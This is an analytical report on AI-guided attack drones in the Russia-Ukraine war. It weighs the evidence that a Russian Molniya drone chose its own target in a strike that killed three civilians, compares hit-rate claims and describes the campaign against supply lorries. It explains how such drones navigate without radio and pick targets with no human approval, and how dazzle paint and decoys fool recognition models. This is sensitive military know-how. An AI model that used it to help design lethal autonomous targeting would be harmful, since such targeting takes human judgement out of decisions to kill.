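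Two days later Beskrestnov warned that Russia had begun using the autonomous Molniya on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia and that drone detectors would no longer save people (DSnews's *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния"* (2026)). Many portable detectors work by picking up the signals between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that exchanges no such signals would not set them off.

"Mass" may be an exaggeration. One group of 10 a day would come to about 300 a month, while Russia reportedly launched roughly 2,200 Molniya-2s of all kinds in September 2025. But Ukrainian specialists had described the drone before it killed anyone at the petrol station, so they did not invent it afterwards to explain the deaths.

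### The strike on 6 July

The drone that killed the three civilians was in a group of about six. Russian operators had sent it towards a particular petrol station, according to The Insider's summary of Kramer's New York Times investigation. It failed to get around a nearby building and exploded. Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*, which carries a Norwegian news agency's summary, says it crashed into a wall.

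The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, who was 41, and Roman Karpii, who was 48.

Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and other Molniyas that had struck the city. They told The New York Times that the drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and that none of the six was transmitting radio signals. They found Jetson Orin computers inside Molniyas.

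One computer was not encrypted, so the experts could read its contents. They found images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on its programmed course. They also said the code showed which types of object, including propane tanks, the developers had trained the system to recognise and attack.

The investigators used these findings to reconstruct how such an attack works. Before launch, a person programs a route to the petrol station. The drone follows the route by comparing its camera picture with the stored images. When the drone gets close, its software searches the picture for an object it was trained to recognise, such as a propane tank, and steers the drone towards it without anyone seeing the picture or approving the target.

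Bondar called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Her April study had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U. Both statements can be true if the earlier casualties were injuries or poorly documented deaths.

### How strong is the evidence?

There are three main ways the drone could have worked. A pilot could have steered it, it could have flown to a preset point, or its software could have picked an object near the station. Most of the findings fit more than one of these explanations:

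| Finding | A pilot steered it | It flew to a preset point | Software picked the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No operator antenna or radio signal | Very hard to explain | Fits | Fits |
| Stored terrain images | Possible, as a navigation aid | Fits | Fits |
| Camera and Jetson Orin | Possible | Fits, for navigation | Fits |
| Code that lists types of target | Possible, to highlight targets for the pilot | Hard to explain | Fits |

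A pilot can control a drone without radio through a fibre-optic cable, but the drone has to carry a spool of it. No spool appears in the published findings, and the investigators could hardly have missed one, because some of the Molniyas failed to explode and stayed largely intact.

The evidence against a preset point is almost entirely in the code. A drone needs terrain images and a fast computer to reach fixed coordinates without GPS, so their presence is also consistent with a preset point. The list of targets is stronger evidence, because a drone that only has to reach a point does not need to recognize a propane tank.

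Ukrainian officials described the code to reporters, but the published accounts do not reproduce it. An outside engineer would want to check whether the recognition program sends its results to the autopilot. A program that only recorded what the camera saw could have the same list of objects without steering the drone. The code might also show what confidence score a match needed before the drone attacked, and whether the drone could attack outside a set area.

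It is also unclear which drone the readable computer came from. Meduza says it was in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while The Insider says experts found the Jetson modules in the wreckage of other Russian drones. Officials showed the reporters two wrecked drones and let them photograph the Nvidia module in each, but the newspaper's article shows no remains of the drone from the fatal attack.

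The inference about the fatal drone may therefore rest partly on its similarity to the others. That is reasonable for drones of the same type attacking the same city within a few weeks. But Russia was still experimenting, and drones that look identical can run different software.

The crash is weak evidence of whether the drone chose its own target. The drone may have locked on to a propane tank and flown straight at it without treating the building as an obstacle. It may also have drifted off course and hit the wall before it recognised anything, in which case the software never selected a target. A series of attacks in which Molniyas hit tanks at several stations would be better evidence, especially if the drones had to turn towards the tanks at the end. None of the accounts describes such a series.

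Nvidia looked at the photographs and independently confirmed that they showed its Jetson Orin, but it could not tell from them what the software did. According to Digi.no, Bondar told The New York Times that the Nvidia chips were the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with AI. That is a more cautious claim than saying AI chose the target on 6 July.

Russian sources offer little to compare with this. Neither Meduza's nor The Insider's account includes a response from the Russian military. Lenta.ru had reported on 1 July that a Molniya had attacked without a pilot, but it cited Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian official, so its report is not a Russian admission.

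Some later reports have left out the uncertainty. In October LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) stated as fact that analysis of the wreckage had shown that the drone selected its own target. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that Russia very probably built Molniyas to pick out objects by themselves, if the officials described the code accurately, and that the drone which killed the three civilians was probably one of them.

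### Did the software choose the target or only the aim point?

Even if the software worked as the investigators think, people chose the petrol station. Arguably, the station was the target and the software only decided which part of it to hit. Many guided weapons similarly steer towards a particular part of a ship or vehicle after a person has selected that ship or vehicle.

On the other hand, the drone was looking for a propane tank, and no person had approved the particular tank it would attack. Under the American directive, the drone could still count as semi-autonomous if its operator had selected a specific group of targets. Selecting the propane tanks at one station might meet that condition, but selecting any propane tank the camera finds nearby probably would not.

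The difference depends on how far the drone can search. If it can arrive anywhere within 100 m of the intended point, the possible area is about 3 hectares, and a station measuring 50 m by 50 m covers only 8 percent of it. If the software has no boundary, it may find a gas tank behind a workshop or a house before it finds the one at the station. A 1 km search radius would cover about 314 hectares.

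The published accounts do not indicate whether the Molniya had a boundary. Its designers may have wanted recognition mainly to improve accuracy. Planners could find propane tanks on a satellite image because the tanks do not move, but a cheap drone without GPS might miss by tens of metres. Recognising the tank would correct that error.

If software really was in control in the V2U incident, it made a much broader decision than the Molniya's software seems to have made. The drones would have abandoned their planned mission to attack vehicles that nobody had known would be there. However, the physical evidence for the Molniya is better.

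The Molniya's search was probably still autonomous target selection, because software picked the object and nobody could check its choice. In Ruberry's (2026) headline, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, "fully autonomous" describes the flight better than the targeting decision. People chose the city, the station, the time and the type of object, and those choices bear on who is responsible for the deaths. There is also no evidence that the software selected the three people, who were near a building that the drone hit on its way to something else.

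Developers could easily widen a narrow search without changing the aircraft, by replacing the tanks on the target list with lorries or people and enlarging the search area. The new target-recognition model might be much less reliable, because military lorries and soldiers move, hide and look like civilian lorries and civilians.

### Ukraine's tests in Crimea

Ukraine is testing AI systems that select targets independently in Russian-occupied Crimea, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told The New York Times. No deaths from these attacks have been reported, according to Meduza.

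Fedorov is a good source for the existence of the tests because he ran the ministry until recently and the disclosure was awkward for Ukraine, which officially does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Testing such weapons does not strictly contradict that position.

But the published accounts leave out nearly everything needed to compare the tests with the Molniya: the type of drone, the objects it could attack, the size of the search area and whether it hit anything. The lack of reported deaths is also weak evidence that nobody died, because a drone without a link sends back no video and Russia controls access to the places where the drones came down.

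Other Ukrainian drones may have the same ability, including the Hornet, although accounts of its autonomy conflict. LB.ua reported that soldiers from Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said the Bumblebee can distinguish a particular target from a database of them and can work with or without a pilot. "Without a pilot" could mean that the drone finds its own target, or only that it can finish an attack after the pilot has locked on. The second reading fits the manufacturer's statement that a person must designate the target.

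In May 2025 Fedorov announced a "mother drone" that could carry two FPV drones up to 300 km and identify and strike targets autonomously. The startup that built it as the GOGOL-M said it had carried out its first autonomous missions against Russian targets. Stepanenko thought it was unclear how autonomous the drone really was, because it was still in battlefield testing.

### The claim about Chasiv Yar

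An earlier Ukrainian test may have killed people. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist in June 2026 that Ukraine had sent ten autonomous quadcopters to the front near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, about two years earlier. In a setting called "Terminator mode", the drones searched for targets by themselves, with no connection to an operator.

Kokhanovskyy said, "Everything it sees will be killed," according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Pilots later flew other drones over the area to check the results and concluded that the ten quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

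If this is true, the drones could select from a far wider range of targets than the Molniya could, and they attacked people. But nobody watched the attacks. Chasiv Yar was heavily contested, and the pilots who flew over afterwards could not easily have told whether an autonomous drone, a piloted drone or a shell had killed the soldiers. As a drone maker, Kokhanovskyy also had a commercial reason to advertise what the drones could do.

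His own figures do not support the claim that everything the drones saw would die. Two soldiers and a truck account for perhaps three of the ten drones. The other seven may have found nothing, missed or crashed.

Ukraine has not officially confirmed the test. It is unlikely to do so, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), because it has supported United Nations resolutions that emphasise the human role in the use of force. However, Kokhanovskyy spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, and Tom's Hardware reports that officials there described talks with defence companies about relaxing Ukraine's ban on fully autonomous targeting of people.

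One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown that keeping people involved was more effective. Either that or the ban would explain why Ukraine apparently did not repeat the test at the time. The test is technically plausible, since a drone needs only a detector and the guidance software that many FPV drones now have. However, a developer's recollection and a later inspection do not establish that the drones killed anyone.

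### AI in Shahed and Geran drones

The Shahed is an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone that Russia builds under the name Geran. On 19 June 2025 investigators confirmed the first combat use of a Shahed with a camera and an AI module, according to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*. The drone also had a radio control system, so an operator may have chosen its target or steered it.

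Ukrainian investigators have found Jetson computers in Shahed-type drones, but their presence does not show what they were used for. A Jetson could help the drone navigate without GPS, follow an object that an operator had marked, or find a target on its own. The last of these would be most useful against something that moves, such as a train.

Frontliner writes that the Geran-4, a machine-vision drone Russia unveiled in 2026, detects and strikes targets on its own, but it describes no attack, wreck or code that would support this. The claim may be right, but for now the evidence for it is far weaker than for the V2U or the Molniya.

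### Are the drones flying in swarms?

Drones in a swarm respond to one another, for example by dividing up targets or taking over from one that Ukrainian air defences have shot down. A crew can also launch six independent drones along the same route, and from the ground these may look much the same as a swarm.

The V2U is the main candidate. Bondar reports that six or seven of them can fly in formation at different heights. If air defences destroy one, the others reportedly take evasive action and then regroup. She infers that the drones use their cameras to recognise coloured markings on each other's wings and so do not need radio, but says she cannot confirm this.

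The idea is physically possible with a good camera. At 50 m, a camera with a 90-degree field of view covers a width of 100 m, so a marking 1 m wide would span about 7 pixels in an image 720 pixels wide, which is very few for telling colour patterns apart. In an image 3,840 pixels wide, the marking would span about 38 pixels, which should be enough. The camera would also have to point at the other drones, and one pointed at the ground for navigation might not see them.

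There are simpler explanations. Coloured wings could help the Russians tell test versions apart. An ordinary autopilot can make a drone circle a preset point, and several drones with the same instructions would circle together. The first reports of the coloured wings come from May 2025, when V2Us probably still had modems and could have received instructions through the phone network. A recovered V2U with software that identifies the markings and no modem would be much better evidence than the formation.

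Bondar writes that these groups contain six or seven drones, but Frontliner, apparently summarising her study, says that the V2U can coordinate "dozens". The larger number may come from confusing the size of a group with the 30 to 50 drones that Russia reportedly launched each day.

Russian companies have promoted more ambitious swarms. In 2021 Kronshtadt presented the Grom, a large combat drone that would control up to 10 small drones and reassign their tasks in flight. Kronshtadt called the small drones Molniya, but they are a different project from the cheap Molniya drone that reached the front in 2024. The Grom was still in development in 2024. Bondar found no public evidence that Russia had fielded such a swarm, and the Ukrainian soldiers she interviewed had not seen one.

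The Molniyas that attacked Zaporizhzhia were not transmitting, so they could not have coordinated by radio, and none of the findings suggests that they recognised one another by sight. They were most likely separate drones that Russian crews had sent to the same place. The ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar, which Small Wars Journal calls a small swarm, may also have been operating separately. Kokhanovskyy described how each drone looked for targets but did not explain how the ten avoided attacking the same one.

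## How much has AI improved the results of strikes?

AI guidance has very probably increased the share of drone attacks that hit their targets, because jamming brings down many drones that a pilot must steer all the way to the target. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the best-known figures come from interviews, and nobody has published a test in which the same crews attacked similar targets with and without the software.

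### Two claims with different starting points

In March 2025 CSIS reported that "autonomous navigation" had raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. CSIS uses the term for several functions but mostly discusses these figures in relation to terminal guidance. Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed with the figures, which is stronger evidence than one manufacturer's claim but weaker than a count of flights. Some of the companies CSIS interviewed sell guidance software, and people in the same industry may all have heard the same numbers.

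CSIS also says the technology makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. This fits its own figures only if the starting rate was 20 percent, because an increase from 10 to 70 percent would be sevenfold.

Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College in October, reports a smaller gain. He says AI raised the accuracy of FPV strikes from between 30 and 50 percent to around 80 percent, but does not explain how accuracy was measured. If these figures are right, AI made a strike 1.6 to 2.7 times as likely to succeed.

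The two accounts give nearly the same success rate for drones with guidance but differ on the rate without it, and pilot skill explains much of that difference. Operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, while highly skilled pilots typically reach 30 to 50 percent, the same range as Kirichenko's baseline. A Ukrainian officer quoted in 112.ua's *Half of Ukrainian drones do not reach their target* gives 30 to 35 percent as normal. Beginners therefore have much more to gain from the software than experts do.

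AI guidance makes a large difference against a gun with a jammer beside it, but a much smaller one against an unprotected lorry. Units may also calculate the success rate differently, as a share of the missions commanders request, the drones that take off or the drones that reach the target area.

A drone strike may count as a success even if the tank drives away. Drone operators told CSIS that current guidance gets a drone within a "reasonable impact radius". The drone will probably hit the tank somewhere, but it may explode against the thickest armour instead of where the armour is thin.

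### How many drones does one hit take?

If every drone has the same chance of hitting, the average number needed for one hit is 1 divided by that chance. At 15 percent, the middle of CSIS's lower range, a hit takes an average of 6.7 drones, compared with 1.3 at 75 percent. With Kirichenko's figures, the average falls from 2–3.3 drones to 1.25.

CSIS also reports that crews can often achieve their objective with one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Using eight or nine drones per hit implies a success rate of 11 to 12.5 percent, which is what its interviewees gave for ordinary FPV missions, while using one or two implies 50 to 100 percent. The drone counts and success rates are consistent, but they are not independent evidence because they come from the same study, and one may have been calculated from the other.

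An average hit rate doesn't show how much results vary. A crew that sends eight drones, each with a 15 percent chance of hitting the target, has a 27 percent chance of missing with all of them. A single drone with a 75 percent chance is about as likely to succeed as the group of eight. In practice the group may do worse, because a jammer that stops the first drone will probably stop the others too.

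### Jajcay's record of an FPV team

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) has the most detailed first-hand figures. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served with a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas for six months in 2024 and 2025 and recorded how its sorties ended. He counted a hit only if the drone reached the intended target, struck it and exploded.

| What happened | Share of sorties |
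|---|---|
| The drone hit the target and exploded | 43% |
| Enemy jamming brought it down | 31% |
| It hit the target but did not explode | About 10% |
| Another drone's signals interfered | At least 3% |
| Ukrainian jamming brought it down without warning | About 3% |
| Everything else (the remainder) | About 10% |

The last row would include pilots who missed, crashes into trees and power lines, and batteries that died in flight. Jajcay does not give the number of sorties, and his figures cover only one team in one of the most heavily contested sectors. But he had nothing to sell, and his 43 percent is well within the range that CSIS gives for skilled pilots.

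His figures also give an upper estimate of how much guidance software could have helped this team. Jamming and interference stopped about 37 of every 100 sorties. If software had brought all 37 to their targets, roughly 30 would have succeeded, because about one in five drones that hit a target did not explode. That would have raised the success rate from 43 to 73 percent. If the software had saved only half of the 37, the rate would have been 58 percent.

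The rate would have reached 81 percent only if guidance had also prevented every miss, crash and flat battery. A team like this one could therefore reach 70 to 80 percent only with almost perfect guidance, more reliable warheads or a looser definition of a hit.

Axe wrote in July 2026 that AI guidance had largely solved the jamming problem that had disillusioned Jajcay. This is plausible for drones that have this guidance, but jamming was only one of the team's problems. A quarter of its drones had a fault that prevented them from taking off, and the team also turned down missions because of weather, technical problems or interference. Software that steers the last part of a flight doesn't help when snow or a fault keeps a drone on the ground. When Jajcay counted the missions the team turned down, the success rate dropped to between 20 and 30 percent, which implies that the team refused somewhere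 between 30 and 53 percent of requests.

Guidance can still save a lot of money. Jajcay puts the cost of a sortie at about $500, so each hit costs about $3,300 at a 15 percent success rate. With a $100 guidance module on every drone and a 75 percent success rate, each hit costs $800. Jajcay compares the drone with a mortar shell, which costs under $100, though a mortar crew may need several shells.

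He also questions how useful the hits were. Most of his team's sorties were against targets that a mortar or a bomber drone had already struck, and a higher hit rate matters less when the target is already out of action. Only a single-digit percentage of missions achieved something no other available weapon could have done.

### Figures from units in 2026

By 2026, guidance was common on mid-range drones, but reported success rates still varied widely. Pavlo Laktionov, deputy commander of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis Brigade, said in Ukrainska Pravda's *Every third sortie results in a hit* (2026) that roughly one mid-range sortie in three ended in an effective hit. That is about three drones per hit, more than twice the number implied by CSIS's higher range.

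Laktionov called guidance systems a "must-have", so their absence probably does not explain the low rate. Guidance helps only after a drone has survived the flight and a person or software has found a target. The brigade flies up to 200 km behind the front, often against air-defence systems that can shoot its drones down, and Russian interceptors cause it serious problems. A drone that reaches the right area may still not find its target.

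In July 2026 Radio Svoboda's *86% БпЛА долетают до цели. Цели украинской кампании middle strikes*, a report on Ukraine's 1st Separate Centre of Unmanned Systems, gave a much higher figure. According to its headline, 86 percent of the drones "reach the target", but this is not necessarily a hit rate, because a drone that arrives may still miss.

According to Modern Ghana, a Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones puts the Hornet's success rate above 80 percent. The channel has no obvious reason to promote a Ukrainian weapon, although it might exaggerate to persuade Russian commanders to act. It also cannot easily count Hornets that crash on the Ukrainian side soon after launch.

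Long-range drones hit their targets far less often. According to sources cited by RBC-Ukraine in 2026, slightly more than 10 to 12 percent of Ukrainian long-range drones consistently hit their targets deep inside Russia, compared with 3 to 5 percent of Russian Shaheds. Many of the Ukrainian drones navigate by matching images of the ground, but they have to fly through hundreds of kilometres of air defences.

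Other units report the number of hits instead of a rate. An officer with the call sign Chicago, from Ukraine's Omega special forces, said in *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* (Okunev, 2026) that his detachment now gets as many hits in a day as it used to get in a week. This sevenfold rise is similar in size to the largest gain in the CSIS study, but it doesn't measure accuracy. The detachment now has plenty of cheap Hornets and launches them one after another, so hits could have risen sevenfold even if accuracy had stayed the same.

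Chicago credited the rise to the Hornet drone but also to better tactics, more experienced crews, closer work with intelligence units and faster decisions. His answer is more convincing because he had just had great success with the Hornet and could easily have given it all the credit.

### Verified strikes and the points they earn

Ukraine has much larger totals for the whole war. Drone crews record their strikes, and the military checks the video and logs the results in DELTA. On 8 October 2025, Defence Minister Shmyhal said the military had verified more than 130,000 destroyed and damaged targets in the two months since the whole armed forces adopted DELTA, according to Euromaidan Press. Soldiers made up 25 percent of them. That is more than 2,000 targets a day, which matches the daily figure in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's DELTA AI becomes a digital weapon*.

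DroneXL (2026) reports 819,737 video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025. Nearly a third hit soldiers, while 62,000 hit light vehicles, 29,000 hit heavy armour and 32,000 hit other drones. Ukraine verified more than a million strikes in the first six and a half months of 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026). The monthly total rose from about 105,800 in January to 200,218 in June.

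Units earn "ePoints" for every verified strike and can exchange them on Brave1 Market for drones, ground robots and electronic warfare equipment. The system gives crews a reason to film and report their attacks and helps the ministry see which weapons and units do best.

Crews that need points also have a reason to attack wrecks or claim targets that another unit has already hit, which could inflate the count. Jajcay's team mostly attacked targets that others had struck before, so one Russian position could account for several strikes. Reviewers can reject some of these claims, but a short video of an explosion may not show whether a gun worked before it was hit. The total also includes damaged targets, which may be repaired and used again.

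The ministry's figure that drones account for about 90 percent of strikes on enemy targets may be too high. Drones carry cameras, so their hits are more likely to be filmed and counted than those of other weapons. If a mine destroys a lorry at night, for example, there may be no film of it.

For AI guidance, the bias may go the other way, understating its benefit. Guidance matters most when a drone loses its radio link, but the drone then cannot send back a picture of the impact, so a successful attack may go unrecorded unless another drone is watching.

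The totals leave out the drones that failed, so they cannot be used to calculate a success rate. A unit that hits 40 targets with 50 drones has the same total as one that launches 400 to hit 40. The doubling between January and June 2026 could come from better guidance, more drones or more crews. Some of it is probably seasonal. Jajcay notes that winter nights last 14 hours, few FPV drones have night vision, and wind, snow and fog keep drones on the ground.

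The points also make it harder to compare units. Successful units receive more equipment, and in June 2026 the defence minister announced another 5 billion hryvnias ($113 million) for the most effective mid-range units, according to Arab News' *On the ground with Ukraine’s drone forces targeting Russia’s battlefield rear*. If the best crews get the most AI drones, those drones will have good results partly because good crews fly them. The ministry could test for this by comparing each crew's results before and after it received AI guidance, counting every launch.

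### What casualty shares can show

The widely cited casualty estimates have a similar limitation. Kirichenko and Kasapoğlu both say drones cause 70 to 80 percent of casualties. Jajcay thought 60 to 70 percent was probably about right in mid-2025. The CFR, an American think tank, gives 75 to 85 percent in 2026, but only for the "kill zone" near the front, where drones are most common.

All three ranges cover every kind of drone, including ordinary FPVs, fibre-optic drones and bombers. Fully piloted drones still caused most battlefield wounds at the end of 2025, so most of the drones' share cannot be due to AI guidance.

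Drones' share of casualties can rise even if drones do not improve. If drones cause 700 of 1,000 casualties in a month, and artillery and everything else cause the other 300, the drones' share is 70 percent. If a shortage of shells then cuts the 300 to 150, the drones' share rises to 82 percent, although they still cause 700 casualties.

### The campaign against Russian supply vehicles

The strongest case for AI's influence on the war is Ukraine's 2026 campaign against Russian lorries, vans and fuel tankers. An officer of the Azov Corps, which says it developed the tactics, explained them in TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. Each hit destroys more when it lands farther behind the front, because supplies there travel in lorries and trains rather than in a soldier's backpack or a car. A tanker carries several tonnes of fuel,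 while a car may carry 40 litres to the front. Russia also has far more road to protect farther back.

Azov modified the engines and communications of drones with a normal range of about 50 km, including the Hornet, so that they could fly up to 250 km. It began using them in combat in January or February. Commanders assign each unit a section of road. Intelligence officers identify the most important vehicles and cargo, and the crews send drones to hunt along the road. Software helps find vehicles and guides the final approach. The officer said that the drones could attack without human involvement, but that Azov's policy was for the operator to decide.

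According to RSIS, analysts assessed 130 mid-range strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. *Supplying Crimea is turning into a nightmare* (Axe, 2026) reports 630 hits on supply trucks in August and 770 in September, the highest monthly total that year to that point. The May figure may have been counted differently, so the increase since May could be smaller than it looks. The rise from August to September is more reliable, and came even though Russian trucks had begun travelling in convoys with their own air defences.

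The attacks changed how Russia moved supplies. The Star (2026) reports that the Russian-appointed leader of occupied Kherson restricted civilian traffic on a main supply route. The Nemesis brigade said Russian commanders had limited the movement of heavy equipment in the south and were using fields and dirt roads to avoid drones. The Azov officer described fuel shortages in Crimea and other occupied areas.

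It is less clear how much cargo failed to arrive. Events in Ukraine cites an analyst it describes as quite pro-Ukrainian, who estimated that drones hit at most 1 to 5 percent of the vehicles on key roads. According to the Ukrainian publication Strana, which the blog also cites, such strikes would have little effect on the front unless they became tens or even hundreds of times more frequent.

But even a small percentage of losses could do serious harm. If the estimate is the risk on each journey, a lorry that makes 30 journeys has a 26 percent chance of being hit at the lower rate and a 79 percent chance at the higher one. An army losing vehicles and drivers that quickly would struggle to replace them, even if nearly all of each day's cargo arrived. If the estimate instead covers a whole month's traffic, the losses would be much easier to bear.

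### How much of the campaign's success is due to AI?

AI guidance made the drones harder to jam, but the Azov officer estimated that electronic warfare was only about 10 percent of Russia's counter-drone effort. The rest included nets, interceptor drones and soldiers with shotguns. Because he was estimating effort rather than losses, jamming may account for more than 10 percent of the drones lost. He also valued AI for navigation and finding targets, and said it let crews launch several drones at once.

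Range and communications were essential too. The Kyiv Independent attributes part of the campaign's early success to Azov putting Starlink terminals on its Hornets, which let operators watch distant roads. The Hornet was also cheap enough to use against ordinary lorries, which would rarely justify a more expensive weapon.

The number of Ukraine's mid-range and long-range sorties also rose sixfold in ten months, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s E-300 drone bombers come home full of bullet holes*. Even with no improvement in accuracy, that would produce about six times as many hits.

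Ukraine's strikes deep inside Russia also made the roads easier to reach. Justin Bronk, an analyst quoted in RUSI's *How Ukraine's new drone tactics are causing chaos for the Russian army* (2026), says they forced Russia to spread out its air defences, leaving fewer near the front. The Insider's *Ukraine's "middle strike"* says higher production, specialised units and networks that connect reconnaissance to strikes also helped, but that all this only brought Ukraine closer to parity with Russia in attacks on supplies. Russia had therefore been ahead in such attacks without winning the war, which is a reason to doubt that they are decisive by themselves.

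### Did AI drones change the course of the war?

Euromaidan Press' *Just reaching the front line has become very risky* suggests that the campaign against supply vans may explain why Russia's spring offensive stalled. Axe wrote in July that AI-assisted mid-range drones "may prove to be a decisive development". Tucker goes further in *How Ukraine won the first great robot war*, crediting a combination of air and ground drones, autonomy and swarming with changing the direction of the war.

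Russia's advance slowed. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) wrote on 25 May 2026 that Russian gains were approaching net zero and that Ukraine's mid-range strikes were helping to open a new phase of the war. It added that neither army could yet carry out operational manoeuvre, meaning large, coordinated movements that break through a front and exploit the gap.

An analyst in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* says better use of drones helped weaken Russia's attacks, but attributes much more of the change to "a better integration of drones, infantry, artillery and other tools". As a result, Ukrainian brigades suffered fewer casualties and began to recover their strength. RUSI's earlier paper *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* (2025) warned that relying too heavily on drones was causing Ukraine's forces significant problems.

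The timing supports this view. The Ukrainian monitoring group DeepState counted only 141 square km of Russian gains in April, when the campaign against supply vehicles was still new. The hundreds of monthly hits that Axe reports came later, in August and September. Attacks on lorries also take time to affect an offensive, because units can first use up their stored fuel and ammunition.

Rob Lee, an expert on the Russian military, told the Kyiv Independent that Ukraine was doing better because of its short-range drones and new methods against Russian infiltration. Ukraine's defence minister said that 35,203 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded in April, about 250 for every square km gained. If this official figure is even roughly right, Russia was losing infantry fast enough that its advance could slow even without a fuel shortage.

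RUSI's explanation is therefore more convincing for the spring slowdown, although it is based on its analyst's judgement rather than a measurement. The case for AI is stronger for the supply campaign, where guidance let a few operators attack moving vehicles far behind the front. That campaign may have kept Russia from recovering later in the year.

George Barros of ISW warned at the end of May that Ukraine's advantage might not last, because Russia would very likely develop countermeasures. The record number of hits in September suggests that Russia had not yet found an effective one.

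## What makes automated targeting fail?

Guidance software can keep a drone on course after jamming cuts its radio link, but it cannot help if the camera shows only fog or the model mistakes a plywood dummy for a howitzer. An attack can also fail because the software loses a moving target, the drone never reaches the target area, or the target's mapped location is hours out of date.

### Fog, darkness and leaves

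Fog droplets scatter light, so distant objects fade into the background. If visibility is 200 m, a drone flying at 100 km/h reaches its target about seven seconds after the target comes into view. A guidance system that normally locks on at 400 m has to get within 200 m to do so.

In autumn 2025, a high-ranking Ukrainian officer estimated that 30 to 40 Russian soldiers at a time could infiltrate the city of Pokrovsk in fog or rain, compared with at most 10 in fair weather, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk*. The estimate covers ordinary piloted drones as well as those with AI, and the institute did not think the weather was decisive. A Ukrainian analyst quoted in the BBC's *Fog helps Russian forces push deeper into key Ukrainian city of Pokrovsk* said Russia had also deliberately targeted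 FPV pilots, leaving fewer crews to spot small groups.

Thermal cameras can help in fog. While bad weather apparently kept smaller drones on the ground, Ukrainian special forces sent FP-2 attack drones against Russian troops near the village of Zatyshok. The drones' thermal cameras showed the position just clearly enough for operators to attack it, according to Euromaidan Press' *Peering through fog, Ukrainian jets and drones blast Russian troops in Pokrovsk*. An FP-2 carries a 100 kg warhead, so a good thermal camera is easier to justify on it than on an FPV drone that costs a few hundred dollars.

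Soldiers can also hide from thermal cameras. Yurii Fedorenko, commander of the Achilles drone regiment, said in 2025 that special cloaks made Russian soldiers almost invisible to some drones at night. His crews sometimes used munitions to make the soldiers reveal themselves (Babaiev, *Russian forces vanish under advanced camouflage to dodge Ukrainian drones*). A better model will not find a person if a cloak or tree canopy removes all trace of them from the picture.

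Cheap equipment makes faint targets harder to detect. CSIS found in 2025 that many FPV drones still used analogue cameras, which are cheap and reliable but have poor resolution. Computing power was also limited on the ground, so the VEZHA team ran its more thorough post-flight analysis only on the most difficult footage.

### Striped lorries and tyres on bombers

In late May 2026, photographs appeared of Russian military lorries with white stripes or leaf-like swirls painted over their bodies and wheels. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) compares the patterns to the "dazzle" camouflage of the First World War, which made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed. The new paint is probably meant to stop software from recognising a lorry while a drone is searching the road.

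A model trained on plain green lorries may give a striped one too low a score to trigger an alert. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, says the striped paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the training images (UT Radionavigation Laboratory, *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones*, 2026). A model that relies on a few specific features can fail when they are missing, a weakness that his laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) calls "brittleness".

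Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only briefly, until developers retrain the model on thousands of images of painted vehicles. Newdick points out that drones could even be trained to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. But Russian soldiers could then paint a different pattern. Schuyler Moore, who was chief technology officer of US Central Command, warned that programmers could spend a lot of time on such problems for very little gain.

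Moore also gave the best-documented example of this kind of failure. Russia began covering parked bombers with old tyres in about August 2023. Moore said in September 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft from above when it has tyres on its wings. She did not give an error rate or describe an attack that failed for this reason.

There is less evidence that the stripes work. Paint does not affect thermal cameras, according to a Defense Express report cited in United24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*. An analyst in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) says the effect depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, and on whether the paint also hides heat. Charter97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment* (2026) reports that Russian military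 bloggers also had doubts. One said the paint was useless against a drone under manual control, and a human pilot may find a striped lorry easier to spot.

The paint did not stop Ukraine's campaign against supply lorries, which reached 770 reported hits in September. It may still have saved some vehicles, but nobody has published how many lorries had stripes or how often drones missed them.

### Do decoys still work?

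CSIS reported in March 2025 that decoys are among the main problems for recognition software, and that inflatable tanks and fake artillery confuse both algorithms and operators. In the same study, CSIS also says that AI software "counters decoys and camouflage" because it does not get tired and can pick up small differences that people miss. Both statements can be true if the software recognises familiar decoys but not new ones. CSIS reports no test of this, though it says developers retrain their models frequently because the enemy keeps changing its methods.

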